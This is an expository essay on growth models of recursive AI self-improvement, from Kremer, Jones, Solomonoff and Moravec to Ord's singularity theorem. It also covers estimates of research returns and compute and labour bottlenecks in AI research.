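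World population is an example. In the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, more people have more ideas and better technology feeds more people, so population grows in proportion to its own square (p = 2). Ord reports Kremer's finding that over the last million years the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population, as the model predicts. The curve eventually goes to infinity, but population growth departed from it in the 1970s. The model had described most of human history, yet a forecaster in 1960 could not have learned from the curve alone that it would stop fitting about a decade later.

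The value of p depends on how one measures capability. If A has exponent p, then A^m has exponent 1 + (p − 1)/m. For example, if A has exponent 1.2, its square has exponent 1.1 and its square root has exponent 1.4, but all three reach infinity at the same time. The logarithm of A does too, because it grows without limit whenever A does. Ord concludes that the choice of measure affects whether growth counts as superexponential, but mostly not whether it has a singularity.

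Some infinities come only from the choice of measure. If an AI stopped making mistakes, its mean time between failures would become infinite, but its share of correct answers would only reach 100%. Ord calls this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. He thinks METR's time horizon could produce one, so an infinite horizon would not imply infinite intelligence.

### Deriving the exponent from a model of research

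Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth gives p a meaning. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Two teams working at the same time may try the same idea or get in each other's way, so doubling the researchers usually less than doubles progress, and λ is at most 1. The exponent β, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, measures how much harder ideas become to find.

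If the number of researchers is fixed, the growth exponent is 1 − β. This is below 1 whenever ideas get harder to find, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

Now suppose that AIs do all the research. Let A be their computational efficiency, meaning how many AI researchers a given amount of computing power can run, and let C be the computing power available. The research workforce is then L = C × A. Putting that into Jones's equation gives

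dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays constant, this has the same form as the equation at the start of the section, with

p = 1 + λ − β

Here is one doubling with invented values, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4:

1. Efficiency doubles, so the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.
2. Because some of their work overlaps, they make 2^0.6 = 1.52 times as much progress.
3. Ideas are now harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.4) = 0.76.
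4. The growth rate is therefore 1.52 × 0.76 = 1.15 times what it was, and the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long.

That is the p = 1.2 row of the first table. With a fixed number of human researchers, steps 1 and 2 no longer apply, and each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the one before. Replacing the human researchers with AIs makes progress speed up instead of slow down, even though ideas get harder to find at the same rate in both cases.

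The loop accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which would put p slightly below 1, but one uncertain estimate so close to 1 is not enough to determine whether p is above or below it.

Even when p is below 1, the feedback matters if computing power, C, keeps growing. If λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6, for example, then p = 0.8. If human researchers did the work and their number grew at the same rate as C, efficiency would eventually grow at λ/β, or two-thirds, of that rate. With AIs as the researchers, it would eventually grow at λ/(β − λ) times the rate of C, or twice as fast as C. Efficiency would still grow exponentially, but three times as fast as with human researchers. A forecaster who looked only for a shrinking doubling time would miss this speed-up once the transition to AI researchers was complete, because the doubling time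 would be constant again.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Computer scientists had written down such loops before economists turned to AI. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a society that spends a fixed sum every year on machines able to do computer science. His model has two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

The variable c is the size of the computer science community, including the machines, with the human community counted as 1. The variable x is the computing power a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and R is yearly spending. In the first equation, the community grows as money buys machines. In the second, computing power gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose 0.173, which is (ln 2)/4, so that people alone would halve the cost of computing power every four years. Once machines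 have doubled the size of the community, halving the cost takes two years.

| Yearly spending R | Years to match the human community at constant prices | Years until c becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 21.51 |

The last column gives Solomonoff's own figures. An exact solution of his equations puts each date five to seven weeks earlier. Spending a hundred times less makes the wait for the infinity less than five times as long, because the date depends more on falling prices than on the amount spent.

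In 1985 Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain would cost $10 million, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving would reduce that to about $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1 in his model, which then reaches infinity about 11 years later, in the mid-2030s, provided that somebody has worked out how to build the AI. Solomonoff conceded that "infinity is a bit high", but thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He considered the continued fall in computing costs the critical assumption, because each past fall had needed a radically new technology.

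In Jones's terms, Solomonoff set λ to 1 and β to 0, so twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and each halving of cost takes no more work than the last. That gives p = 2, as in Yudkowsky's later version. In an afterthought to the essay, Solomonoff suggested that λ might be above 1 for machines, because human scientists can exchange ideas only through the narrow channel of language, whereas the parts of one large machine could share everything. This is a good reason not to assume that a λ measured on people applies to AIs. However, copies of the same AI may be more likely to have the same ideas, which would lower λ.

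Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, modelled the handover from people to computers. People add to knowledge at a steady rate, and computers add to it at a rate proportional to their speed. Each addition to knowledge multiplies that speed by a fixed factor. While people do nearly all the work, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. With a doubling time of 24 months for people alone, his equations give these figures:

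| Computers' contribution compared with people's | Doubling time at the current growth rate | Time left until the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23.8 months | 160 months |
| 10% | 21.8 months | 83 months |
| Equal | 12 months | 24 months |
| 10 times | 2.2 months | 3.3 months |

Anyone watching the trend would have little warning of the singularity. When computers contribute a tenth as much as people, the doubling time has fallen by only about two months, yet the singularity is less than seven years away.

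Moravec thought his assumption about speed was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But weaker assumptions also led to a singularity. In one version, the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow only in proportion to knowledge.

Hal Finney raised a more basic objection on a mailing list in 1999. He doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating ever more computers and people would waste some of their effort. The parameters β and λ represent these two effects, respectively. A singularity is still possible with both effects, but it depends on the values of β and λ, which have to be measured.

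### Superexponential growth without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, every exponent above 1 leads to infinity, so it is easy to assume that faster-than-exponential growth always has a singularity. Ord's August 2026 paper shows that it doesn't. He replaces A^p with a general function f(A) that stays positive. A small rise dA then takes a time of dA / f(A), and adding up these times gives the total needed to climb from the starting level to infinity:

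t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A0 to ∞

If the integral is finite, the model has a singularity at t*. Otherwise, A remains finite at every finite time, however fast it grows. For f(A) = kA^p, the integral is finite only when p is above 1.

Ord's main example of growth that accelerates without reaching infinity in a finite time is dA/dt = A log A. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, but A would still take an infinite time to become infinite. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A grows as an exponential of an exponential.

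Counting doublings shows how this can happen. If A starts at 2 and the units are chosen so that the first doubling takes four months, the second takes 2.3 months and the third 1.7. N doublings take a total of 4 × log2(N + 1) months, which rises more slowly as N grows but has no upper limit.

| Number of doublings | Total months with A log A | Total months with p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 23 |
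| 100 | 27 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 31 |
| 1 million | 80 | 31 |

The model without a singularity is ahead for about the first 200 doublings. A hundred doublings is already a factor of about 10^30, far more than anyone needs to forecast. Whether a model has a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how fast it grows over a realistic range.

Ord suggests that A log A could arise, for example, if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as the total rises, because there are more colleagues to learn from. But even slight duplication of work, or ideas becoming slightly harder to find, could cancel this small gain, and he accepts that this is a narrow case. Moravec had found the same double exponential in 2003, and noticed that squaring the logarithm brings the singularity back.

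The test's integral runs to infinity, so measurements over a finite range can't show whether it converges without an assumption about the shape of f. Suppose AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. Fitting the equation with A^p to this growth would predict a singularity. But if the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date. Ord treats a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

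### Why generation time matters

An AI has to design and train its successor before the successor can help with the research. The length of one such cycle is the generation time. Differential equations leave out this delay because in them every improvement feeds back immediately.

A loop with a fixed generation time can't have a singularity, however large the gains become, because by any given date it has completed a finite number of generations, each adding a finite amount. For example, if each generation adds A², A grows as a double exponential, whereas under the differential equation dA/dt = A² it reaches infinity in finite time.

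Doubling times can hide this difference. Here are two invented loops, with times in months:

| Generation | Loop X: length | Loop X: gain | Loop Y: length | Loop Y: gain | Doubling time in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 2 times | 6 | 2 times | 6 |
| 2nd | 6 | 4 times | 3 | 2 times | 3 |
| 3rd | 6 | 16 times | 1.5 | 2 times | 1.5 |
| 4th | 6 | 256 times | 0.75 | 2 times | 0.75 |

Loop Y reaches infinity after 12 months. Loop X has improved eightfold by then and about 33,000-fold by month 24. Loop X keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity.

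Under Ord's Singularity Theorem, a loop has a singularity if and only if its generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without limit. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition because it allows infinitely many steps in a finite time. If the generations take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, their total is infinite, so no gain per generation is large enough to produce a singularity. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total is finite, and a gain of only 1/n per generation is enough.

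Ord argues that a smooth model with a delay gives the same result as a model with separate generations. When the rate of progress depends on the level A had one generation ago, a fixed delay still rules out a singularity. Ord uses the smooth model to answer the objection that separate generations are artificial because AI companies improve their systems through many small changes.

The minimum length of a generation depends on what the AI is improving. In Ord's examples, developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the most advanced chips, could take decades, while improving pretraining, a model's initial training on a large body of data, could take months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software around the model, in seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, and their gains soon run out if the model itself stays the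 same. The slower loops could become much shorter, but each probably has a minimum length. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

### From a human-paced to a machine-paced exponential

With a minimum generation time, the likely path begins with the exponential growth that human researchers produce. As AIs take over the work, generations get shorter and growth becomes superexponential. Once generations reach the minimum time, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, provided that each generation still improves A by a fixed proportion. Finally, A approaches some ceiling and levels off.

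Suppose each generation doubles A. The first takes four months, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The table gives the level after the last completed generation.

| Months elapsed | Fixed four-month doubling | Minimum of one month | No minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| 16 | 16 | 128 | 128 |
| 20 | 32 | 2,048 | Infinite |
| 24 | 64 | 32,768 | – |

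The last two columns are identical up to month 16, so no one could tell from that period's data whether there was a minimum. After that, the loop with a minimum doubles every month, which means it grows about 4,000-fold a year. It has no singularity, but by month 24 it has reached 512 times the level of the fixed-doubling forecast.

Ord's case against a literal singularity is convincing, but it rules out much less acceleration than one might think. Ord himself warns that progress could become dangerously fast without a singularity. According to Wiblin (2026), who interviewed him in July, Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, with the emphasis on "probably".

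The example also assumes that a one-month generation brings as large a gain as a four-month one. The gain may be smaller, because a shorter generation leaves less time for experiments. If each generation adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion, growth becomes linear once generations reach their minimum length.

The height of the final ceiling is just as uncertain. An AI might reach the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data long before any limit on intelligence itself. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect friction to bend hyperbolic growth into an S-shaped curve, but they say nobody knows when the bending will start. If the ceiling in the example were a million times the starting level, the loop with a minimum would reach it before month 30, so its machine-paced exponential growth would last only about a year.

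### Growing efficiency or growing intelligence

The derivation from Jones's equation describes a growing number of AI researchers whose ability stays fixed. Doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Ord therefore calls the result a labour explosion, and points out that it does not model the growth of intelligence itself. Economists make this choice for a practical reason: they can measure efficiency without agreeing on a scale for intelligence.

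Ord regards such a model as something of a lower bound, because AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent and would presumably do some of both. That is reasonable for the amount of research AIs do, but less reliable as a forecast of their capabilities. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would let today's methods succeed in fields where answers can't be scored cleanly.

Research depends partly on judgement, and in METR's November results, models did worse on tasks that call for it. This suggests that a thousand times as many AI researchers could, with enough computing power, run a thousand times as many experiments and still choose the wrong ones. In Jones's equation, that would appear as a low λ.

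## Estimating the returns to AI research

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Progress then speeds up if λ is greater than β, and fades if β is greater. Data are rarely good enough to pin down the two parameters separately, so economists usually estimate their ratio, the returns to research:

r = λ / β

The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort raises efficiency by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The same chips can then run 2.8 times as many AI researchers. Twice as many would be enough to keep progress steady, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is 0.5, doubling the effort raises efficiency by a factor of only 1.4, and the next doubling takes longer.

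The growth exponent from the last section was p = 1 + λ − β. Since λ equals rβ, this is the same as

p = 1 + β(r − 1)

So r determines whether progress accelerates, and β affects how sharply. Ord uses r for the growth exponent itself, which has the same threshold of 1 but differs at other values. The table holds λ at 0.6 and starts each case with a four-month doubling.

| Returns to research r | Growth exponent p | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings in total |
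|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 1.87 times the last | 2,360 months |
| 0.8 | 0.85 | 1.11 times the last | 67 months |
| 1 | 1 | The same | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 1.10 | 0.93 times the last | 30 months |
| 3.6 | 1.43 | 0.74 times the last | 15 months |

With r at 1.2, the first ten doublings take only ten months less than they would at a constant pace.

### One estimate, step by step

In the long run, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model, efficiency grows at λ/β times the rate of research input. That ratio is r, so two observable numbers are enough to estimate it:

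r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research input

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, applies it to AI companies.

1. The computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year, so efficiency doubles 1.33 times a year.
2. Staff at the leading companies has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since late 2022, or 1.24 doublings.
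3. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives r = 1.07.

Each doubling of research input therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two that sustains the loop. If efficiency had grown about 6% more slowly, r would be 1. Tadepalli's 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, and r is above 1 in 56% of his simulations. (His model has a second condition, on how quickly AI takes over new research tasks.)

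The formula assumes that both growth rates have been steady long enough to settle into balance, but staff growth at AI companies jumped after the release of ChatGPT. The speed of progress depends on the number of researchers, so it responds only gradually to a hiring boom, and dividing by the boom's growth rate makes r look too low. Tadepalli also acknowledges that his two rates cover different periods. His main efficiency figure covers April 2024 to November 2025, and some of the others go back to 2012.

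The definition of research input matters even more. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho warn in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) that in a young field, a narrow measure can grow far faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. AI research is a good example. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year. With that figure in the denominator, r is 4.4. Adding experimental computing power as an input, with two-thirds of the weight, makes total input grow faster and lowers r to 0.8. All three versions use the same efficiency data.

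### Estimates for chips, chess and AI

The best-known evidence on research returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, or 4.2 doublings of research effort. Chip density doubled about 21 times over the same 43 years or so. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of density (r was about 5), even though ideas got much harder to find.

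For productivity in the US economy as a whole, their figures imply an r of only about 0.3. But economists can't observe this productivity directly. They infer it from the growth left after accounting for labour and capital, and Erdil and colleagues show that this remainder depends on the model. For example, if some growth came from using resources less wastefully, better ideas explain less of it and r is lower.

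Bloom and his co-authors also had to leave out many fields because they couldn't match the progress to the research behind it. For example, the falling price of light reflects work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they did not know how to add up all that research. The remaining fields have usable data but may not be typical.

Software is a closer comparison for AI research. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program updated frequently between 2013 and 2024. They measured efficiency by how much less computation a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. Progress was uneven, with a jump in 2020 when the program adopted neural networks, so they developed statistical models that allow for random drift and sudden jumps instead of dividing one growth rate by another.

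Even with better statistics, researchers have to choose how to measure research input. For chess, they could count the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. Erdil and colleagues would like to use the measure that best predicts progress, but they often found that no measure did significantly better than assuming research effort had no effect. Research effort must have had some effect, because people wrote the improvements, so this result is an artefact of sparse, noisy data. But it means that a precise-looking estimate of r can rest on very little evidence.

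Several later estimates concern AI itself. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, compared how fast efficiency doubles in various fields of software with how fast research input grows in each. Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) then produced a central estimate. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) made separate estimates for language models and computer vision. The ranges below come from Tadepalli's compilation.

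| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields of software | – | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | AI, mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

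Most of the central values are above 1, but this is weaker support for acceleration than it looks. Several estimates rely on computer vision, and Tadepalli took one of his figures for staff growth from Ho and Whitfill, so an error in the shared data would move them together. Whitfill and colleagues' figure of 0.95 for OpenAI is also a value of r, and it is below 1. Davidson and Houlden's range spans the whole opening table, in which the time for ten doublings runs from almost 200 years to 15 months.

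*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses an r of 1.25, based on work by Erdil and colleagues. With λ at 0.4, this gives a β of 0.32 and a p of 1.08, so each doubling takes about 5% less time than the last. The model allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in β. If that means β could be about three times higher or lower, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 4.

### How fast does efficiency improve?

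The numerator, the rate of efficiency progress, is the most disputed input. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress takes off, more than learning all the other inputs together.

The rate of progress is easy to measure for some software, such as SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers ran solvers from 2019 on computers from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Both combinations solved a similar number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

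Retraining every old language model at today's scale would be expensive, so researchers have to infer algorithmic gains from models that companies trained for other purposes. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho and colleagues, did this with 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli, it found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with an interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold efficiency gain each year, which people usually round to three.

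Later estimates are higher. In December 2025 Epoch AI put the gain at about six times a year, with a range from 1 to 50. The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) put it at 16 to 60 times a year for catch-up progress, meaning the fall in the compute needed to match what a leading model has already achieved. Here is what each figure does to r if research input grows at Tadepalli's rate:

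| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3 times | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI, December 2025 | About 6 times (1 to 50) | 2.1 (0 to 4.5) |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 16 to 60 times | 3.2 to 4.8 |

Because r depends on the number of doublings, estimates of the yearly gain that differ twentyfold, from 3 to 60, give values of r that differ less than fourfold. That difference still matters. If r is 1.3, the loop accelerates gently, and a modest error in the estimate could mean that it doesn't accelerate at all. If r is above 3, the loop would still accelerate despite most of the objections to the data.

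The estimates disagree partly because they hold different measures of performance fixed as compute falls. Ho and colleagues used how well a model predicts text, which mostly reflects its initial training. Benchmark scores also capture later gains, such as those of reasoning models. Tadepalli cites a benchmark-based index by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in which software added 0.30 points a year and compute 0.27. If training compute was growing 4.5-fold a year, the software gains were equivalent to about a 5.3-fold yearly increase in compute, which is close to Epoch AI's figure. But compute and algorithms improved together, so attributing slightly more of the gain to one leaves less for the other, which is one reason a range can be as wide as 1 to 50.

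Catch-up progress is faster partly because followers know which methods worked and can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. A company at the frontier can distil its own models too, but it has to train the large one first. MIRI's figure is therefore a good guide to how quickly a known capability becomes cheap, but it probably overstates how quickly a company with fixed compute could keep improving its best system.

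The self-improvement loop also depends on how much compute it takes to run AI researchers, whereas these three estimates concern the compute needed for training. The price of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and the score. Those figures are far too high to use as r's numerator, because they include cheaper hardware, changes in profit margins, and savings in running costs that companies achieved through extra training. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can make a model about 10 times cheaper to run. If the stock of chips is fixed, that extra compute has to be taken from other uses.

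After adjusting for hardware, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of 3.2 times a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Of the measurements, this is the most relevant to the loop, and Tadepalli gives it half the weight in his average. It comes from a small set of openly available models over a short period, so it isn't conclusive, but it is much closer to the 2024 figure than to MIRI's.

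### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that self-improvement is unlikely to sustain the growth that an intelligence explosion requires. His reasons are that good ideas get harder to find, some research steps hold up others, and physical limits eventually constrain progress. Intelligence may also grow much more slowly than the resources behind it, as the ratings of chess programs did.

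Davidson's approach can answer the point about ideas getting harder to find, because β already accounts for it. Every estimate of r above 1 comes from a field in which ideas were getting harder to find but performance still grew faster than research effort. Moore's law, the kind of example Thorstad uses, needed 18 times as many researchers, yet it has the highest r of all. Ruling out acceleration requires showing that ideas get harder to find quickly enough to prevent it, and the AI data don't show that.

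They don't show the opposite either, and Thorstad's word "sustained" makes his position easier to defend. He can accept that r is above 1 today, provided it soon falls. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β starts at 0.5, so that r is 1.2, but β rises by 5% with each doubling of efficiency. The first doubling takes four months and the fifth about 3.4. By then r has fallen below 1, and the doublings start to take longer. Efficiency has risen 32-fold, but progress has never been more than a fifth faster than at the start. An r of 3 would allow many more doublings before the acceleration stopped, since β would have to triple first.

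Thorstad's point about intelligence depends partly on the scale used, as with Ord's reply about chess ratings, but it does identify a step that r leaves out. An r above 1 means that efficiency accelerates, and a forecaster still has to convert efficiency into capability. If the time horizon grows as effective compute to the power 0.454, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, a thousandfold gain in efficiency (ten doublings) would lengthen the horizon only about 23-fold. A 40-hour horizon would grow to about 900 hours, which is still a substantial gain.

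### Why past returns may not last

A constant β means ideas get harder to find at a steady rate, but AI research may have had an unusually easy start. Tadepalli gives two examples of gains that researchers can make only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. If much of the past decade's progress came from such fixes, the next decade's r will be lower. It could also be higher, since reasoning models opened up new improvements when the older ones might have been running out.

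Gundlach and colleagues (2025) raise a more specific doubt by examining where the gains came from. They retrained older designs with and without particular innovations and extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. The innovations they could account for made training 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining innovations, which would have helped a model of any size, made training only about 2.6 times more efficient over those 11 years, or 9% a year.

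Suppose a new method is no better than the old one in a small training run, but its efficiency relative to the old one doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A company that makes its training runs a million times larger gets six doublings, a 64-fold gain, from this one idea. Anyone who measures efficiency along the way will see steady algorithmic progress, even if nobody discovers anything else. That progress stops when compute stops growing, so it couldn't sustain a software intelligence explosion, which by definition happens without more compute.

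With efficiency growth of 9% a year, r would be about 0.1, and the loop would die out almost immediately. That estimate is too low, because a company that discovered the method today, with large training runs already under way, would get the 64-fold gain at once, though it would lose the later growth in the advantage. For a loop on fixed chips, r is therefore probably between 0.1 and the estimates that ignore scale. Tadepalli gives the 9% figure one-sixth of the weight in his average. Splitting that weight between his other two training-based estimates would raise his r from 1.07 to 1.24.

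The labour side of the ratio may change as well. Erdil and colleagues cite the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that a field's newest researchers may be less productive than its average ones. If that is true of AI companies, headcounts exaggerate how fast research input grew, and the true r is higher. An AI workforce would not have this problem, because the millionth copy of a model is as able as the first. On the other hand, staff who already use AI get more done than the same number of people would without it, and treating all of that output as human makes r look too high. Tadepalli assumes that AI's contribution was small over the period he measured, which was reasonable for 2023 but will be less so each year.

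## Allowing for work that AI cannot do or speed up

The condition that r must exceed 1 applies to a loop in which AI does all the research and needs nothing except the chips it runs on. Suppose instead that 20% of research time goes on steps that AI can't hurry, such as waiting for a training run to finish. If AI does everything else S times faster, the speed-up of the whole is

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/S)

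| Speed-up of the other 80% | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 100 times | 4.8 times |
| Unlimited | 5 times |

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. It rules out endless acceleration, but a fivefold speed-up would still shorten a doubling time of four months to 24 days. The limit assumes that the slow share stays at 20%. If AI learned to do half of the remaining work, the limit would rise to tenfold.

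### Easy and hard substitution

Researchers can often get by with less of the slow work. For example, a team short of computing power can think harder about which experiments to run. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (unrelated to the S-shaped curve in METR's formula). If σ is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use about 2% more compute per researcher.

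A standard formula combines research labour L and experiment compute E into total research effort F:

F = [s × L^ρ + (1 − s) × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here s is the weight on labour. Suppose s is 0.5, both inputs start at 1, and AI multiplies labour by 100 while experiment compute stays the same.

- With easy substitution (σ = 2), ρ is 0.5, and effort rises to (0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × 1)² = 30.
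- With hard substitution (σ = 0.5), ρ is −1, and effort rises to 1 / (0.5/100 + 0.5/1) = 1.98.

| Research labour | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 times | 266 | 32 | 2.00 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

At σ = 1, the formula becomes F = L^s × E^(1−s), so effort has no ceiling but grows more slowly than labour. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this middle case for technological research in general and sets s to 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70% of spending on research and development. A hundredfold increase in cognitive labour then raises research effort 25-fold. AI research depends more on equipment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost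 of developing AI models. With s at one third, the same increase in labour raises effort only 4.6-fold.

### Two answers from the same data

Most of the debate about bottlenecks concerns compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what a software intelligence explosion requires at each value of σ when experiment compute is fixed. In terms of the returns to research r, the conditions are:

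| Substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Easy (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| Middle case (σ = 1) | r × s above 1 |
| Hard (σ below 1) | Ideas must get easier to find as AI improves |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI. The middle case is also hard to meet, because if s is one third, r has to exceed 3, and most central estimates of r are between 0.8 and 1.9.

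These conditions describe only what happens eventually. Acceleration could continue for some time even with σ below 1, because the ceiling on research effort can be high. With s at 0.5, the ceiling is 2 when σ is 0.5, 16 when σ is 0.8, and 512 when σ is 0.9.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period, so they measured how much companies increased their compute per employee in response. They estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that compute can easily substitute for researchers.

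A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so useful experiments may have to grow along with the best models. When Whitfill and Wu then replaced compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

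An invented company shows how the same history can support both answers:

| Quantity | Change over the period |
|---|---|
| Pay per researcher | Doubles |
| Price of a unit of compute | Halves |
| Number of researchers | Doubles |
| Compute for research | 72 times |
| Compute for one frontier training run | 72 times |

1. Researchers become four times as expensive relative to compute, and compute per researcher rises 36-fold. That gives σ = log 36 / log 4 = 2.6.
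2. An experiment at frontier scale needs 72 times as much compute at half the price, so it costs 36 times as much. Relative to pay, the increase is 18-fold.
3. The company can run as many of these experiments as before, so the number per researcher halves. That is a small response to an 18-fold rise in relative price, and it gives σ = log 2 / log 18 = 0.24.

Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The one that counts compute has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the regression changes σ, which would stay about the same if that version were correct.

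The version that counts experiments has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, as reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-scale experiments the same for every company in every year, so the data contain no variation in the input that matters most. The ratio is also in doubt, because Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 in which experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, though the two figures may define research compute differently. A constant error in the ratio would have little effect on the result, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, the assumption could badly distort it.

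Whitfill and Wu are co-authors of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings "inconclusive". The paper proposes that AI companies randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

Better research methods could also ease the compute bottleneck. If a test at a thousandth of frontier scale were reliable enough, the compute for one full-sized experiment would be enough for a thousand small ones. Whitfill and Wu include this kind of saving but hold it constant, so it doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion happens. For it to have an effect, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, which is possible but would be hard to forecast from the past behaviour of human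 researchers.

### When the human share keeps shrinking

Tadepalli studies a different bottleneck, the research tasks that only people can do. In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he divides research into tasks and lets AI improve in two ways. Its capability is the share of tasks it can do at all, α. Its efficiency is how much research labour a unit of compute supplies on those tasks.

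Let L be the human workforce and X the AI workforce, measured by how many researchers it could replace on the tasks it can do. Total research output is

R = [α^(1/σ) × X^ρ + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

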